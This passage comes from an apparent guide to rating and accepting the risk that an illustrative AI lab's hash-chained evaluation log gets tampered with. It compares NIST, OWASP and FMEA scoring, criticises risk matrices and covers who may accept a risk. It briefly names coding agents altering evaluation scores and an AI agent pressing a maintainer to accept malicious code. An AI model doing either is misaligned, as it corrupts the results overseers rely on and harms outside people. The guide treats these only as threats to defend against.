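| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
| Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very Low |
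| Very Low | Low | Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

Moderate likelihood and Moderate impact give a Moderate risk. If a reviewer thought the impact was only Low, the risk would be Low even before the lab built a hash chain. The choice between "noticeably" and "significantly" therefore affects the rating as much as anything the lab has measured.

The likelihood table is symmetrical, so swapping its two inputs never changes the result. The risk table gives more weight to impact, so an almost certain event with a Low impact is a Low risk, while an unlikely event with a Very High impact is a Moderate one. A symmetrical risk table would rate a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an international standard for managing information security risks, bases the criteria for judging a risk on the organisation's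 objectives and circumstances. By that principle, a lab should use a symmetrical table only if it would mind the nuisance and the disaster equally, which a research group that depends on its reputation probably wouldn't.

### Where detection enters the rating

Detection can lower all three inputs. Deterrence lowers the likelihood that tampering begins, a response completed before first use lowers the likelihood of harm, and repairing the damage afterwards lowers the impact.

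| Illustrative case | Tampering begins | Harm follows | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Response ends before first use | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Check runs, but nobody reads the alerts | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| A program acts on each score within an hour | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
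| Same program, but the lab can reverse most of the damage | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Check halves tampering and does nothing else | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The second row describes the lab's ordinary situation and supports the "Low" in the one-line entry. The third row has the same hash chain, anchor and nightly job, but the risk is as high as with no check.

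Deterrence alone hardly affects the rating. Halving the tampering to one event a year leaves the first input at Moderate, and even a fall to Low would not help, because Low and High still combine to Moderate. Deterrence alone would bring the risk down to Low only if tampering became rarer than once in ten years, which is less than a twentieth of its present rate.

The lab can roughly check whether its figures support a Low likelihood of harm. NIST scores its five values from 0 to 100, with 5 to 20 for Low, 21 to 79 for Moderate and 80 to 95 for High. These scores are not strictly probabilities, but the lab has nothing better to compare its figures with. If the lab reruns the verification just before using any result, only the 10% of tampering it misses reaches first use. Since 90% of that does harm, the likelihood of harm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, which is in the Low range.

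Without that last verification, about one in eight detectable changes also gets through because it happens too close to first use. This raises the likelihood of harm to about 19%, which is just within the Low rating.

The result also depends on the detection rate, because the likelihood of harm stays at 20% or less only if the lab detects at least 78% of tampering. A test that found 18 of 20 planted alterations would not establish this, because the lower end of its confidence interval is 68%. At that rate, the likelihood of harm would be 29%, and both the likelihood and the risk would be rated Moderate. A test that found 180 of 200 would have a lower end of about 85%, which would be enough if the planted alterations resembled real tampering. If tamperers switched to false scores and detection fell to 45%, the likelihood of harm would be about 50%.

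### Counting the same benefit twice

Suppose the lab used the log to help decide which models to release, so the impact of tampering was Very High. With timely detection, the overall likelihood would be Low and the risk Moderate. An author might then also lower the impact to Moderate because the lab would catch the tampering quickly. The risk would come out as Low, but the author would have counted timely detection twice, since it was already the reason for lowering the likelihood of harm.

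Impact describes how severe the harm is when it occurs. Once the check works, most of the remaining harm comes from tampering that it missed. The lab cannot quickly reverse damage it does not know about, so the impact of missed tampering may well be higher than average. An author can reasonably claim a lower impact for tampering that the lab finds after first use and then repairs, as in the fifth row of the table above, but should rate missed tampering separately.

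The rule for combining the two likelihoods can also determine the rating. NIST provides a table, but it also allows an organisation to use the larger value, the smaller value, a weighted average, or only one of the two. If the illustrative lab used the larger value, its overall likelihood with timely detection would be Moderate, and the risk would stay Moderate. NIST expects organisations to state which rule they use. They should also choose the rule before seeing the result.

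### OWASP's detection factor

Unlike NIST's method, the Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a software security foundation, scores detection separately. It calculates likelihood as the average of eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers (their skill, motive, opportunity and the size of the group) and three describe the weakness (how easy it is to find, how easy it is to exploit and how widely known it is). The eighth is intrusion detection, which scores 1 for active detection within the application, 3 for activity that is "logged and reviewed", 8 for "logged without review" and 9 for "not logged".

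Moving one factor from 9 to 3 lowers the average of the eight factors by 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. That is small compared with the width of OWASP's bands, in which an average below 3 is Low, 3 to just under 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High.

For the illustrative log, an insider might score 6 for programming skills, 4 for a possible reward, 7 for needing some access, and 2 for belonging to a small group of developers. The weakness might score 7 for being easy to discover, 5 for being easy to exploit, and 6 for being obvious. These seven scores total 37. The eighth score, for detection, is 9 with no detection and 3 with the daily check. The likelihood is therefore (37 + 9) ÷ 8 = 5.75 with no detection and (37 + 3) ÷ 8 = 5 with the daily check, and both are Medium. If nobody reviews the log, the likelihood is 5.625, only 0.125 lower than with no log.

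OWASP lets users give some factors more weight, but extra weight on detection would not make the lab's likelihood Low. Detection scores 3 in the example with the daily check, so the extra weight could only pull the average towards 3, which is still Medium. The method also gives the same score whether the review happens within an hour or after a month, and the lab's case for accepting the risk depends on that difference.

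Traceability, by contrast, has a large effect. OWASP averages four factors for technical impact, and one of them is whether the organisation can trace an attacker's actions to an individual. Suppose the lab rates the log with the lowest options for lost confidentiality (2) and lost availability (1), 3 for a few seriously corrupted records, and 7 for "possibly traceable". The average is 3.25, or Medium. If personal signing keys and protected access records made every change "fully traceable", the last factor would drop to 1 and the average to 1.75, or Low. The overall severity would also fall from Medium to Low, even though a false score would mislead the team just as badly.

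A rater who had already lowered the motive score because tamperers fear exposure would count traceability twice. OWASP recommends using business impact, such as financial loss and damage to reputation, whenever the rater has good information about it, which would avoid the double counting. OWASP also acknowledges years of debate about how it weights attackers' skill, and points readers to "more mature" methods, including NIST's guide.

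### Multiplying by detection

Engineers have long scored detection in failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a method for working out how a product or process could fail. In its traditional form, a team scores the severity of each failure, how often its cause occurs, and how well the existing checks would detect it. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and 10 is the worst, so a 10 for detection means the checks would almost certainly miss the problem. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

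Detection has much more influence here than in OWASP's average. If the illustrative lab gave tampering a severity of 5 and an occurrence of 4, improving detection from 9 to 3 would cut the product by two-thirds, from 180 to 60, compared with a 13% fall in OWASP's likelihood score.

The main criticism of multiplying the scores is that they are ranks. An event with an occurrence score of 8 happens more often than one with a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as often, so multiplying that score by another rank has no clear meaning. Wolters Kluwer makes the same objection to a British aviation-safety matrix, whose numbers imply that a remote but hazardous event is exactly twice as risky as an improbable but major one.

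Multiplying the scores can also rank a severe failure below a minor one because the severe failure is easier to detect. A fault that could kill someone might score 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, giving 80. A minor fault with scores of 3, 6 and 6 gets 108, so a team working down the list would deal with the minor fault first.

In 2019, two car-industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three scores with "action priority". Teams still give the scores, but they look up the combination in a table that assigns a High, Medium or Low priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The method still relies on judgement, and it ranks how urgently a team should act rather than measuring risk.

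FMEA has one advantage for the tampering problem, which is that manufacturers usually ask whether they would find a fault before the product reaches the customer. This is much like asking whether a lab would find a false score before first use. NIST's method can include the same question under the likelihood of harm. Because it has no separate detection score, it also gives an author less opportunity to claim credit for detection that comes too late.

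### When a matrix gets the order wrong

A table that turns likelihood and impact into a risk level is a risk matrix, and matrices can rank risks incorrectly even if every input is right. The risk analyst Tony Cox set out the problem in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain one of Cox's examples. Risk equals frequency times severity, and more severe events happen less often, so that frequency = *z* − severity. The matrix has only two rows and two columns. It rates a risk as Low if both inputs are low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. If *z* is 0.75 and each axis divides at 0.5, the results include these:

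| Severity | Frequency | Frequency × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every Medium risk on this line has a product below 0.125, and every Low risk has a product above it. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof, points out that a random ranking would do better than the matrix when severity falls as frequency rises, as it does here.

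Cox's example is artificial because real risks do not fall exactly on a line. But Vatanpour and colleagues expect a looser version of the pattern to be common, since organisations work hardest to make their worst events rare. The illustrative log may follow this looser pattern too, with frequent minor accidents and occasional damaging fraud.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Even so, no real infection rated Medium had a lower calculated risk than one rated Low. They found such reversals only after they generated four hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated Medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a calculated risk of 3 was rated Low. They concluded that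 the problem was genuine but limited in practice, at least for these data.

For the real infections, the calculated risks within the Low category ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. A reader who sees only "Low" cannot tell which end of that range a risk is near.

Reversals can also come from looking at single events and ignoring how often they recur. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses a matrix from a US military standard to compare a fuel leak of one ounce five times an hour with one of 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the 10-pound leak gets the higher risk rating. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much.

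NIST's tables produce a similar contradiction for the illustrative log, rating the same harm differently depending on how the author divides the threat into entries. With timely detection, the lab has 2 tampering events a year and 9% of them do harm, which makes 0.18 harmful events a year and a Low risk. If the author writes a separate entry for the tampering that the check misses, that tampering happens 0.2 times a year and does harm 90% of the time, which again makes 0.18 harmful events a year. But the tables now rate the likelihood of tampering Low and the likelihood of harm High, so the overall likelihood and the risk are both Moderate.

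Dividing a threat into several entries can also make it look smaller. Suppose a threat involves 2 events a year, with a Moderate likelihood of doing harm and a Moderate impact. As a single entry, its risk would be Moderate. If it were split into four entries, for accidents, ambitious researchers, coding agents and intruders, with half an event a year in each, all four would be Low. NIST warns that several moderate risks can add up to a higher one, and the same applies to low risks. The lab should therefore write the expected number of harmful events a year beside the rating. Here that number is 0.18, or about one every five and a half years, compared with 1.8 without the check.

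### When raters disagree

People can also read the same scale differently. Some of the best evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. A rater makes eight judgements about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs special privileges, and a formula turns them into the score. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how much risk it creates, but its raters have the same difficulty fitting messy cases into fixed categories.

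Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally. They first consulted experienced raters to identify common types of flaw and the most disputed judgements. Each survey participant then scored four flaws from written descriptions. Participants were inconsistent about how an attacker reaches the system, whether a victim has to take some action, and whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. They disagreed even about very common flaws such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

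Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same descriptions of the flaws again, and 68% of these participants gave different severity ratings. If that figure includes everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, perhaps a quarter of the individual ratings changed (0.75⁴ is about 0.32, the share of people who would have changed none).

The survey may exaggerate the disagreement in ordinary work. Wunder and colleagues chose contentious judgements, and participants answered a questionnaire, whereas a real evaluation usually involves about ten people. But the judgements they chose depend little on where an organisation uses the software. A threat-model rating depends heavily on that context, so the lab's raters could disagree more than the survey participants did.

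A more experienced rater might not be much more accurate. The accuracy of the scores depended more on which judgement people were making than on their work experience or their knowledge of the CVSS documents, which three in ten had never read. This suggests that a lab should define its categories more clearly before it looks for better raters. For example, it could agree that a wasted week of computing is a Low impact and a retracted paper is a Moderate one.

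### The case for keeping the ratings

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these criticisms. Julian Talbot (2018) values matrices for producing timely results in a workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased people, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings with them. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices, because building one can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong. They want the results to inform decisions but not drive them. Similarly, 85% of respondents in the CVSS survey found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

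A numerical rating would still depend on judgement. The lab's estimate of 2 tampering events a year is a guess, and multiplying it by other figures can make it look like a measurement. NIST notes that quantitative methods lose much of their rigour when subjective estimates are buried inside them. For a log with few known incidents, a rating in words with a few rough numbers beside it is probably about as precise as the evidence allows.

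This defence works only if people treat the rating as a summary of reasons they can inspect. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, lists "centering bias", the tendency of raters to favour the middle of a scale, among the known deficiencies of risk matrices. NIST's Moderate covers scores from 21 to 79, so an unsure rater can choose it for a wide range of risks. Without the reasons, a reader cannot tell whether the rater judged the risk to be Moderate or chose the middle because they were unsure.

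### Writing a rating that others can check

NIST recommends noting the reason beside each value, which helps someone else reach the same result or see where theirs differs. In *Reproducing a Security Risk Assessment Using Computer Aided Design*, Shaked (2025) tried to reproduce a published assessment of an autonomous ship using only the original article. One diagram of the ship's systems included an internet connection and another did not, and the article disclosed only some of the 52 attack scenarios the assessment had identified. Shaked knew of no earlier scholarly attempt to reproduce a security risk assessment, so it is hard to say how typical these gaps are.

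NIST also allows ranges in place of single values. For the illustrative log with the check running, the rating might look like this:

| Input | Rating | Plausible range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering begins | Moderate | Moderate | The lab expects 2 events a year, and anything from 1 to 10 gives the same value |
| Harm follows | Low | Low to Moderate | The lab detects an estimated 90% and verifies the log before use; below 78% this becomes Moderate |
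| Impact | Moderate | Low to Moderate | Most errors waste a week, but an unnoticed one could misdirect the team for months |
| Risk | Low | Low to Moderate | About 0.18 harmful events a year; the range comes from the uncertain detection rate |

The lab can also use the range to decide what to do next. A larger test of the detection rate might settle the rating. Narrowing the impact estimate would not, because the risk is Low at either impact value as long as the likelihood of harm stays Low.

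Finally, two people should rate the risk independently before discussing it, then compare every input as well as the result. Suppose both rate the likelihood of tampering with the log as Moderate. One then rates the likelihood of harm as Low and the impact as Moderate, and the other rates the likelihood of harm as Moderate and the impact as Low. Both arrive at a Low risk, but the first is relying on the check to catch false scores in time, while the second thinks false scores would do little damage. If the check later stopped working, the first rater would have to change the rating and the second might not. If the raters cannot settle such a difference, they should record both views and the range between them.

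## Deciding whether detection is enough and recording the decision

The illustrative log has a Low rating with a range that reaches Moderate, but nobody has yet accepted that risk. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, risk analysis produces a level of risk, risk evaluation compares that level with criteria, and acceptance is a further decision. NIST's Risk Management Framework, the procedure US government agencies follow before they put a computer system into use, similarly separates these steps. According to NIST's *RMF Authorize Step FAQs*, the current version has separate tasks for determining the risk, responding to it and deciding whether to authorise the system.

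A team has to set its acceptance criteria before it rates the risk, because a team that already knows its log is rated Low will tend to set the limit at Low. Suppose the illustrative lab did this and will accept a risk if the best estimate is Low and the plausible range goes no higher than Moderate. The expected loss must also be below $25,000 a year, and no plausible single event may cost more than $500,000 or harm anyone outside the team.

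Under ISO/IEC's process, if a risk fails the criteria, the organisation adds controls or repeats the assessment, possibly with a different scope. A reviewer should examine any change of scope closely, because a lab can make almost any risk meet the criteria by leaving out the people it would harm.

### Conditions for relying on detection

Six conditions bear on whether a lab can rely on detection alone. The findings for the log are invented, as before.

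| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Finding on the illustrative log |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has tested its detection | Planted alterations, counted by type | The check found 18 of 20 |
| The response ends before first use | Timed responses, including the slow ones | 32 hours at worst in an ordinary week, against 168 hours |
| The lab can reverse the harm | A rehearsal of the reversal | A wrongly chosen experiment wastes about a week |
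| The harm stays inside the team | A list of readers and of what each credential opens | The product group has stopped using the scores, and the lab has replaced the agent's credential |
| The lab can identify the tamperer | Personal signing keys and protected access records | Not yet |
| Prevention costs more than it saves | A price for each alternative | $40,000 a year, to save about $9,000 |

Every lab needs tested detection, because every later figure depends on it. ISO/IEC notes that controls may not always have the effect people assume. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, requires cyber tests before every decision to authorise a system. Under its *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), testers who are independent of the developers measure whether a system can detect an attack, contain it and recover within the time its mission allows. In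 Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026), Rachel Bondi, a technology chief at the US Navy's information warfare command, compares compliance paperwork to inspecting whether a building is up to code. Bondi wants similar measurements to the department's, covering how fast defenders can act on an intruder, get the intruder out and return to normal.

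The lab can accept tampering that it detects but can't prevent only if it can respond before the tampered item is first used or reverse the harm afterward. It can do neither for the hourly program that deletes models, so it needs to prevent the tampering or stop the program.

The lab needs containment because it will miss some tampering, about one event every five years based on the illustrative log. It can't respond to tampering it doesn't know about or reverse the harm, so it can only limit how far a false score spreads.

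The lab does not need attribution as long as its rating does not count deterrence as lowering the risk. If prevention would save more than it costs, accepting the risk wastes money. But the expense of prevention does not justify accepting the risk when a check is untested or outsiders could be harmed. A lab that cannot afford to prevent harm to outsiders can still avoid it by keeping the work off the shared cluster.

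### Arguments for and against accepting

Speed is the usual argument for accepting the risk. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should streamline software adoption with more testing enclaves, experts urge* (2024) describes a military version of this argument, in which developers try out new code in a copy of a real network that connects to nothing sensitive, get feedback from users and quickly refine it. Building an isolated environment takes money, time and expertise, but the experts' case depends on it, so a lab that wants the speed without the isolation has a weaker argument.

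The illustrative team shares write access as part of its normal work. Suppose it logs 40 results a day and a second person needs three minutes to approve each one. That is two hours a day, or 500 hours over 250 working days. At $80 an hour, approvals would cost $40,000 a year, not counting the time researchers spend waiting for them. Reruns are cheap by comparison, at least for evaluations the lab can repeat.

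One argument against accepting the risk is that acceptance becomes a habit. If missed events occur independently at a rate of 0.2 a year, about 82% of years will have none, and the lab will not notice the events in the remaining years. Each renewal therefore looks safer than the last, whether or not the control works. For example, the UK AI Security Institute kept the internet access it had accepted for weaker models until the July 2026 incident.

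Untested alarms are another problem. A lab may have confirmed that its check finds a mismatch, but not that someone responds on a Saturday. The remedies for the two problems are an expiry date and a test that includes the people who respond.

Harm to people who never agreed to the risk is a more serious objection, because it can't be resolved by a test or an expiry date. The maintainer whom an AI agent pressed to accept malicious code had no part in the institute's exercise. The researchers who use the illustrative log benefit from easy write access and bear most of the harm from a false score, so their lab can reasonably decide for them, but not for a stranger. For an internal log of repeatable scores, the arguments for accepting the risk seem stronger to me only once containment has removed this objection.

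### What prevention would save

The cost comparison uses invented figures throughout. Suppose each tampering event that the lab catches costs $2,000 in staff and computing time, and each one it misses costs $30,000 in misdirected work. With 2 events a year and 90% detection, the expected loss is

2 × (0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $30,000) = $9,600 a year

Second-person approval costs $40,000 a year. If it stops 95% of events, it saves 0.95 × $9,600 = $9,120, so the lab would be $30,880 a year worse off.

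The $30,000 is the least certain of these figures, so it helps to ask how high it would have to be before prevention paid for itself. Calling the cost of a missed event *M*, the break-even point is where

0.95 × (1.8 × $2,000 + 0.2 × *M*) = $40,000

Dividing by 0.95 gives $3,600 + 0.2*M* = $42,105, so *M* is about $193,000. The lab needs to be confident that the average cost of a missed event is well below $193,000, but it doesn't need to know the exact figure.

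The break-even point moves a long way with the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Expected loss a year | Prevention saves | Break-even cost of a missed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (tamperers switch to false scores) | $34,800 | $33,060 | $36,600 |
| 68% (lower end of the 20-alteration test) | $21,920 | $20,824 | $61,500 |
| 90% (best estimate) | $9,600 | $9,120 | $193,000 |
| 99% (upper end of the same test) | $4,560 | $4,332 | $1.9 million |

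If a test finds 18 of 20 alterations, the lab could be missing anywhere from 1% to 32% of events. The loss depends mostly on that share, so the break-even cost is uncertain by a factor of about thirty.

If a missed event costs $30,000, prevention pays for itself only when detection falls below about 32%, so a large error in the detection rate alone would not change the decision. The decision is less robust to two errors at once. With 68% detection and missed events that cost $60,000, prevention would save about $39,000 and almost pay for itself. At the original costs and detection rate, prevention also pays for itself at about nine or more events a year, a number that a badly behaved coding agent could plausibly cause.

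The $2,000 figure for a caught event applies only if the lab catches it before first use. The verification just before use takes a few seconds and is well worth running. Without it, about one in eight detectable changes would get through, and if each of those cost as much as a missed event, the expected loss would rise by about $6,500 a year.

The 95% figure also assumes that prevention stops the same proportion of caught and missed events, which write-once storage would not do. It would stop the 1.8 changes a year to anchored entries and, if half of the missed events are same-day rewrites, another 0.1. That is again 95% of events, but it saves only $6,600 because the remaining false scores are among the expensive ones. A lab that could get write-once storage for $5,000 a year should still buy it. The author needs to price each alternative separately, because a cheap option may be worth buying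 even when an expensive one is not.

The lab could also improve detection. On these figures, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $560 a year. Hourly anchors would catch many same-day rewrites at almost no cost, so the lab has little reason to accept that part of the risk for long.

### Why expected loss misleads about rare disasters

Suppose one missed event in a hundred leads the lab to release a faulty model, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss rises to about $19,500 a year. Prevention would save about $18,600 of that, so the comparison still favours acceptance. But if the lab has only $3 million in reserve, accepting the risk also means accepting about a 2% chance per decade of going out of business. The expected loss does not reflect this, because it spreads the $5 million over centuries of operation, and the lab would close the first time the loss occurred.

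The answer also depends on the fraction of missed events that lead to the faulty release, which nobody can measure. If it were one in twenty, the expected loss would be about $59,300 a year and prevention would be worth its cost. At one missed event every five years, the lab would need 500 years to accumulate a hundred of them, and it would not know about most of them.

Expected loss also includes only the costs the lab chooses to count, so it can leave out losses to users harmed by the faulty model.

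The lab's $500,000 limit on a single event addresses this because it applies however unlikely the event is, so a result that could contribute to a $5 million mistake exceeds it. The lab doesn't have to protect the entire log to the same standard, though. If ten results a year feed into release decisions, the lab can have two people rerun those ten independently and store the outputs separately.

### Who may accept the risk

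ISO/IEC defines a risk owner as someone with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. The engineer who built the hash chain may feel accountable for it, but cannot approve $40,000 for prevention and so cannot choose between preventing tampering and accepting the risk. Clause 8.6 of ISO/IEC 27005:2022, on risk treatment plans, has separate headings for approval by risk owners and acceptance of the residual risk.

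NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) gives the decision to an "authorizing official", defined in NIST's *authorizing official* glossary entry as someone who can formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. According to *CA-6*, a NIST control reproduced by CSF Tools, these officials either oversee the system's budget or answer for the work it supports. A lab could use the same test to choose its risk owner.

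The Defense Department's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) is stricter. Authorizing officials can delegate other tasks but not the authorisation decision, and they can revoke an authorisation at any time. The department wants these officials to come from the part of the organisation that needs the system, not only from its IT office. If a system has a High or Very High risk, a chief information officer must also record agreement or disagreement before the system gets full authorisation.

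The illustrative lab can copy this escalation. Its research lead may accept risks that are Low across their whole range, and its research director must decide on any that might be Moderate. The log's risk range reaches Moderate, so the director decides.

Neither of them can accept the risk for another group. Under NIST's *authorization to use*, an organisation can rely on somebody else's assessment of a system, but its own official must still explicitly accept the risk. If the product group wants the scores back on its dashboard, it should read the lab's evidence and make its own decision. The Defense Department allows an exception when its senior risk committee accepts a risk for the whole department. The organisation receiving the system then may not refuse to deploy it. That can work where everyone answers to the same leadership, but a lab and the public do not.

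Federal officials accept risks on behalf of outsiders. NIST's entry for *security authorization to operate* includes risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation among those they accept. But they act as public officials, and a private research director who uses the same wording does not gain that standing.

### A permission that ends with the test

The Defense Department has a formal counterpart to "acceptable for lab", called an interim authorization to test. It lets a team run a system that lacks full authorisation, for testing only. The Department of the Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024) sets out the Army's terms:

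- The team must need live data or an operational environment to meet specific test objectives.
- Nobody may use the system for operational work during the test period.
- An assessor must report on the system's security controls before the official decides.
- The permission ends when testing ends, and after 18 months at the latest.

A lab can adopt most of this without the military paperwork. The ban on operational use is the most valuable part, because it turns the description "only a research system" into a rule that someone can break. The illustrative log would need a modified ban, since the team uses the results to choose experiments. The risk acceptance could permit only that use.

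Under the Department of War's 2026 manual, tests on closed-loop ranges (isolated test environments) need no interim authorization. The department therefore requires less where isolation already limits the harm, but it requires a dated permission when a test touches real data or networks.

The rules for this permission are changing. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes as a replacement for the department's existing framework. A chart in the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* still includes the old "Authorize" step, within a phase called "Onboard". In February 2026, Federal News Network reported that the department had not yet released its update to the framework, and the testing manual that took effect that month still refers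 to interim authorizations. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list with entries as recent as August 2026, shows no change to or replacement for the 2022 instruction. The interim authorization therefore appears to remain in force, but anyone who needs one should check for newer rules.

### Two published entries with no decision in them

Nyxera Labs' *Phase 6 Sprint 6.1* (2026) documents a hash-chained log for a software product, and its section on residual risk is more candid than many. It names the asset and the adversary, and states that someone with privileged access can delete the log file and that the log's "seals" (periodic checkpoint records) sit on the same machine.

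The document does not explain the consequences of that last admission. Without an outside copy or signed seals, both of which Nyxera Labs lists as future improvements, someone who can rewrite the file can probably recompute the whole chain and its seals. The document still lists hash-chain verification as a way to detect tampering, without this qualification. It also omits who runs the verification and how often, so a reader cannot estimate how long tampering could go undetected. It records no rating, owner, condition or expiry date for the risk. A customer could use the document as evidence for a decision, but would have to make the decision separately.

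The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* (2026), which covers an imaginary department's service for awarding grants, has a different weakness. Entry 12 in its closing risk register of 14 threats is that malicious users could alter, remove or clear logs to cover their tracks. The proposed response includes restricting access to the logs and monitoring them for unauthorised changes, but it doesn't specify who would monitor them or on what schedule. It also includes a data loss prevention strategy to stop sensitive data from leaving, which would do little to stop someone from editing a log.

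The register has no likelihoods, impacts, residual ratings, owners or dates. It does not distinguish existing controls from proposed ones, so a reader cannot work out what risk remains today. However, the unit presents the model as an example of what a threat-modelling exercise produces, and a separate table estimates the effort and likely difficulties of each control. A risk owner would need those estimates to compare preventing a risk with accepting it.

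Entry 10 shows why the missing decision matters. A malicious user could change the bank account that receives a grant. The changed details are first used when the payment is made, and money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover, so detection the next morning could be too late. The separate table includes a suitable preventive control, a manual check of requested changes, with an estimated effort of several days. But the control recommended in the register entry is to protect environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run and an unlikely place to keep a payee's bank details. A named owner who had to sign the entry might have noticed that this control didn't fit the threat.

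### The full entry for the illustrative log

The following record replaces "Low: detectable, acceptable for lab". Every name, date and figure in it is illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A researcher, a coding agent or an intruder with a stolen login alters, deletes or inserts log entries, and the team chooses an experiment because of a false score. The lab expects 2 events a year. |
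| Controls in place | Hash chain; nightly anchor in a store that cluster users cannot write to; verification every 24 hours and before each use; 8-hour response; protected snapshots. |
| Evidence | In November 2026 the check found all 18 planted changes to anchored entries. It missed one same-day rewrite and one false score. The slowest response, over a weekend, took 72 hours. The 90% detection rate assumes that real tampering has a similar mix. |
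| Rating | Low, with a plausible range of Low to Moderate. About 0.18 harmful events a year. Moderate without the controls. No credit for deterrence. |
| Alternatives | Second-person approval costs $40,000 a year and saves about $9,120. Write-once storage costs $12,000 a year and saves about $6,600. The lab rejected both on cost. |
| Conditions | The team postpones a decision if verification fails. Coding agents cannot change old entries. No program acts on the scores without a person's approval. The lab reruns a random tenth of its evaluations. |
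| Outside this acceptance | Results the lab cannot repeat, and results that feed into model releases or reports to regulators. Each has its own entry. |
| Decision and owner | Accepted by the research director, who controls the cluster's budget and answers for the team's results. |
| Disagreement | One reviewer rated the likelihood of harm Moderate because the detection test was small. |
| Dates | Accepted 1 December 2026. Expires 1 June 2027, or when the project ends if that is sooner. |
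| Review triggers | A reader outside the team; a program that acts on scores; a new coding-agent model; a false score found by a rerun; a failed condition. |

The log meets the lab's criteria, but not by a wide margin. At 68% detection the expected loss would be $21,920, just inside the $25,000 limit, and below about 62% it would exceed the limit. The random reruns are meant to give some warning if detection is that low. They cover only a tenth of the evaluations, so even one false score among them would suggest that the lab has missed others.

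The director chose six months because the evidence is thin, but the lab doesn't expect to learn much from waiting. With one tampering event expected in that time, there is a 37% chance that none will occur, so six months without an incident would be poor grounds for renewal. Before renewing, the lab should repeat the planted test with more same-day rewrites and false scores.

The threat model can still have a one-line entry, as long as it points to the record: "Low, possibly Moderate; accepted by the research director until 1 June 2027; internal experiment selection only."

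## Revisiting the decision when the use of the system changes

In the example, the research director accepted the risk to the log only for choosing the team's own experiments, and only until June 2027. If another group starts using the scores in February, the hash chain, the anchor and the daily check will work as before, but the director's reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold.

### One threat in three settings

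Trusted Firmware-A's *Generic Threat Model* covers open-source firmware that starts up devices with Arm processors and then runs some of their most sensitive operations. It scores each threat separately for servers, connected devices and phones. Each score is the threat's impact multiplied by its likelihood, both rated from 1 to 5, and a score of 20 or more is Critical.

One of the threats involves debugging hardware, which lets engineers inspect and change the firmware's memory. If a manufacturer leaves it on without authentication, an attacker can do the same.

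| | Server | Connected device | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Not applicable | High (4) | High (4) |
| Likelihood | Not applicable | Critical (5) | Critical (5) |
| Risk | Not applicable | Critical (20) | Critical (20) |

The attacker needs physical access to the device, which the developers consider unlikely for servers. "Not applicable" is a stronger claim than "unlikely", and it may be wrong for a server in a building that several companies share. NIST uses a more careful phrase for such threats, "not currently applicable", and suggests keeping threats on the list even if they seem very unlikely to do harm, so that later assessments can reconsider them.

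Only four of the model's 12 threats are rated differently across settings, and all four involve an attacker with physical access. Someone moving the firmware from servers to phones could therefore start with those four entries instead of repeating the whole analysis.

These are ratings of inherent risk, because Trusted Firmware-A scores likelihood as if there were no mitigations. A phone is still rated Critical (20) in the table even if its manufacturer has disabled the debugging hardware, so that rating is not comparable to the "Low" in the illustrative log, which accounts for the lab's controls. The recommended mitigation is to disable debugging in production releases or require authentication. Engineers need debugging during development, but it becomes dangerous when it stays on in a product.

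A new use can also add a threat to unchanged hardware. In the original model, the firmware's serial port was listed as an outlet for debugging messages, and the only threat specific to it was that those messages might leak information. That threat scored 8 on connected devices and phones and did not apply to servers. Software can also read characters from the port, and a newer text from Trusted Firmware-A adds the threat that an attacker could use this input to tamper with the firmware. This threat scores 25 in all three settings. The code that reads input is off by default, so the threat arises when a manufacturer turns it on.

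### Re-rating the illustrative log

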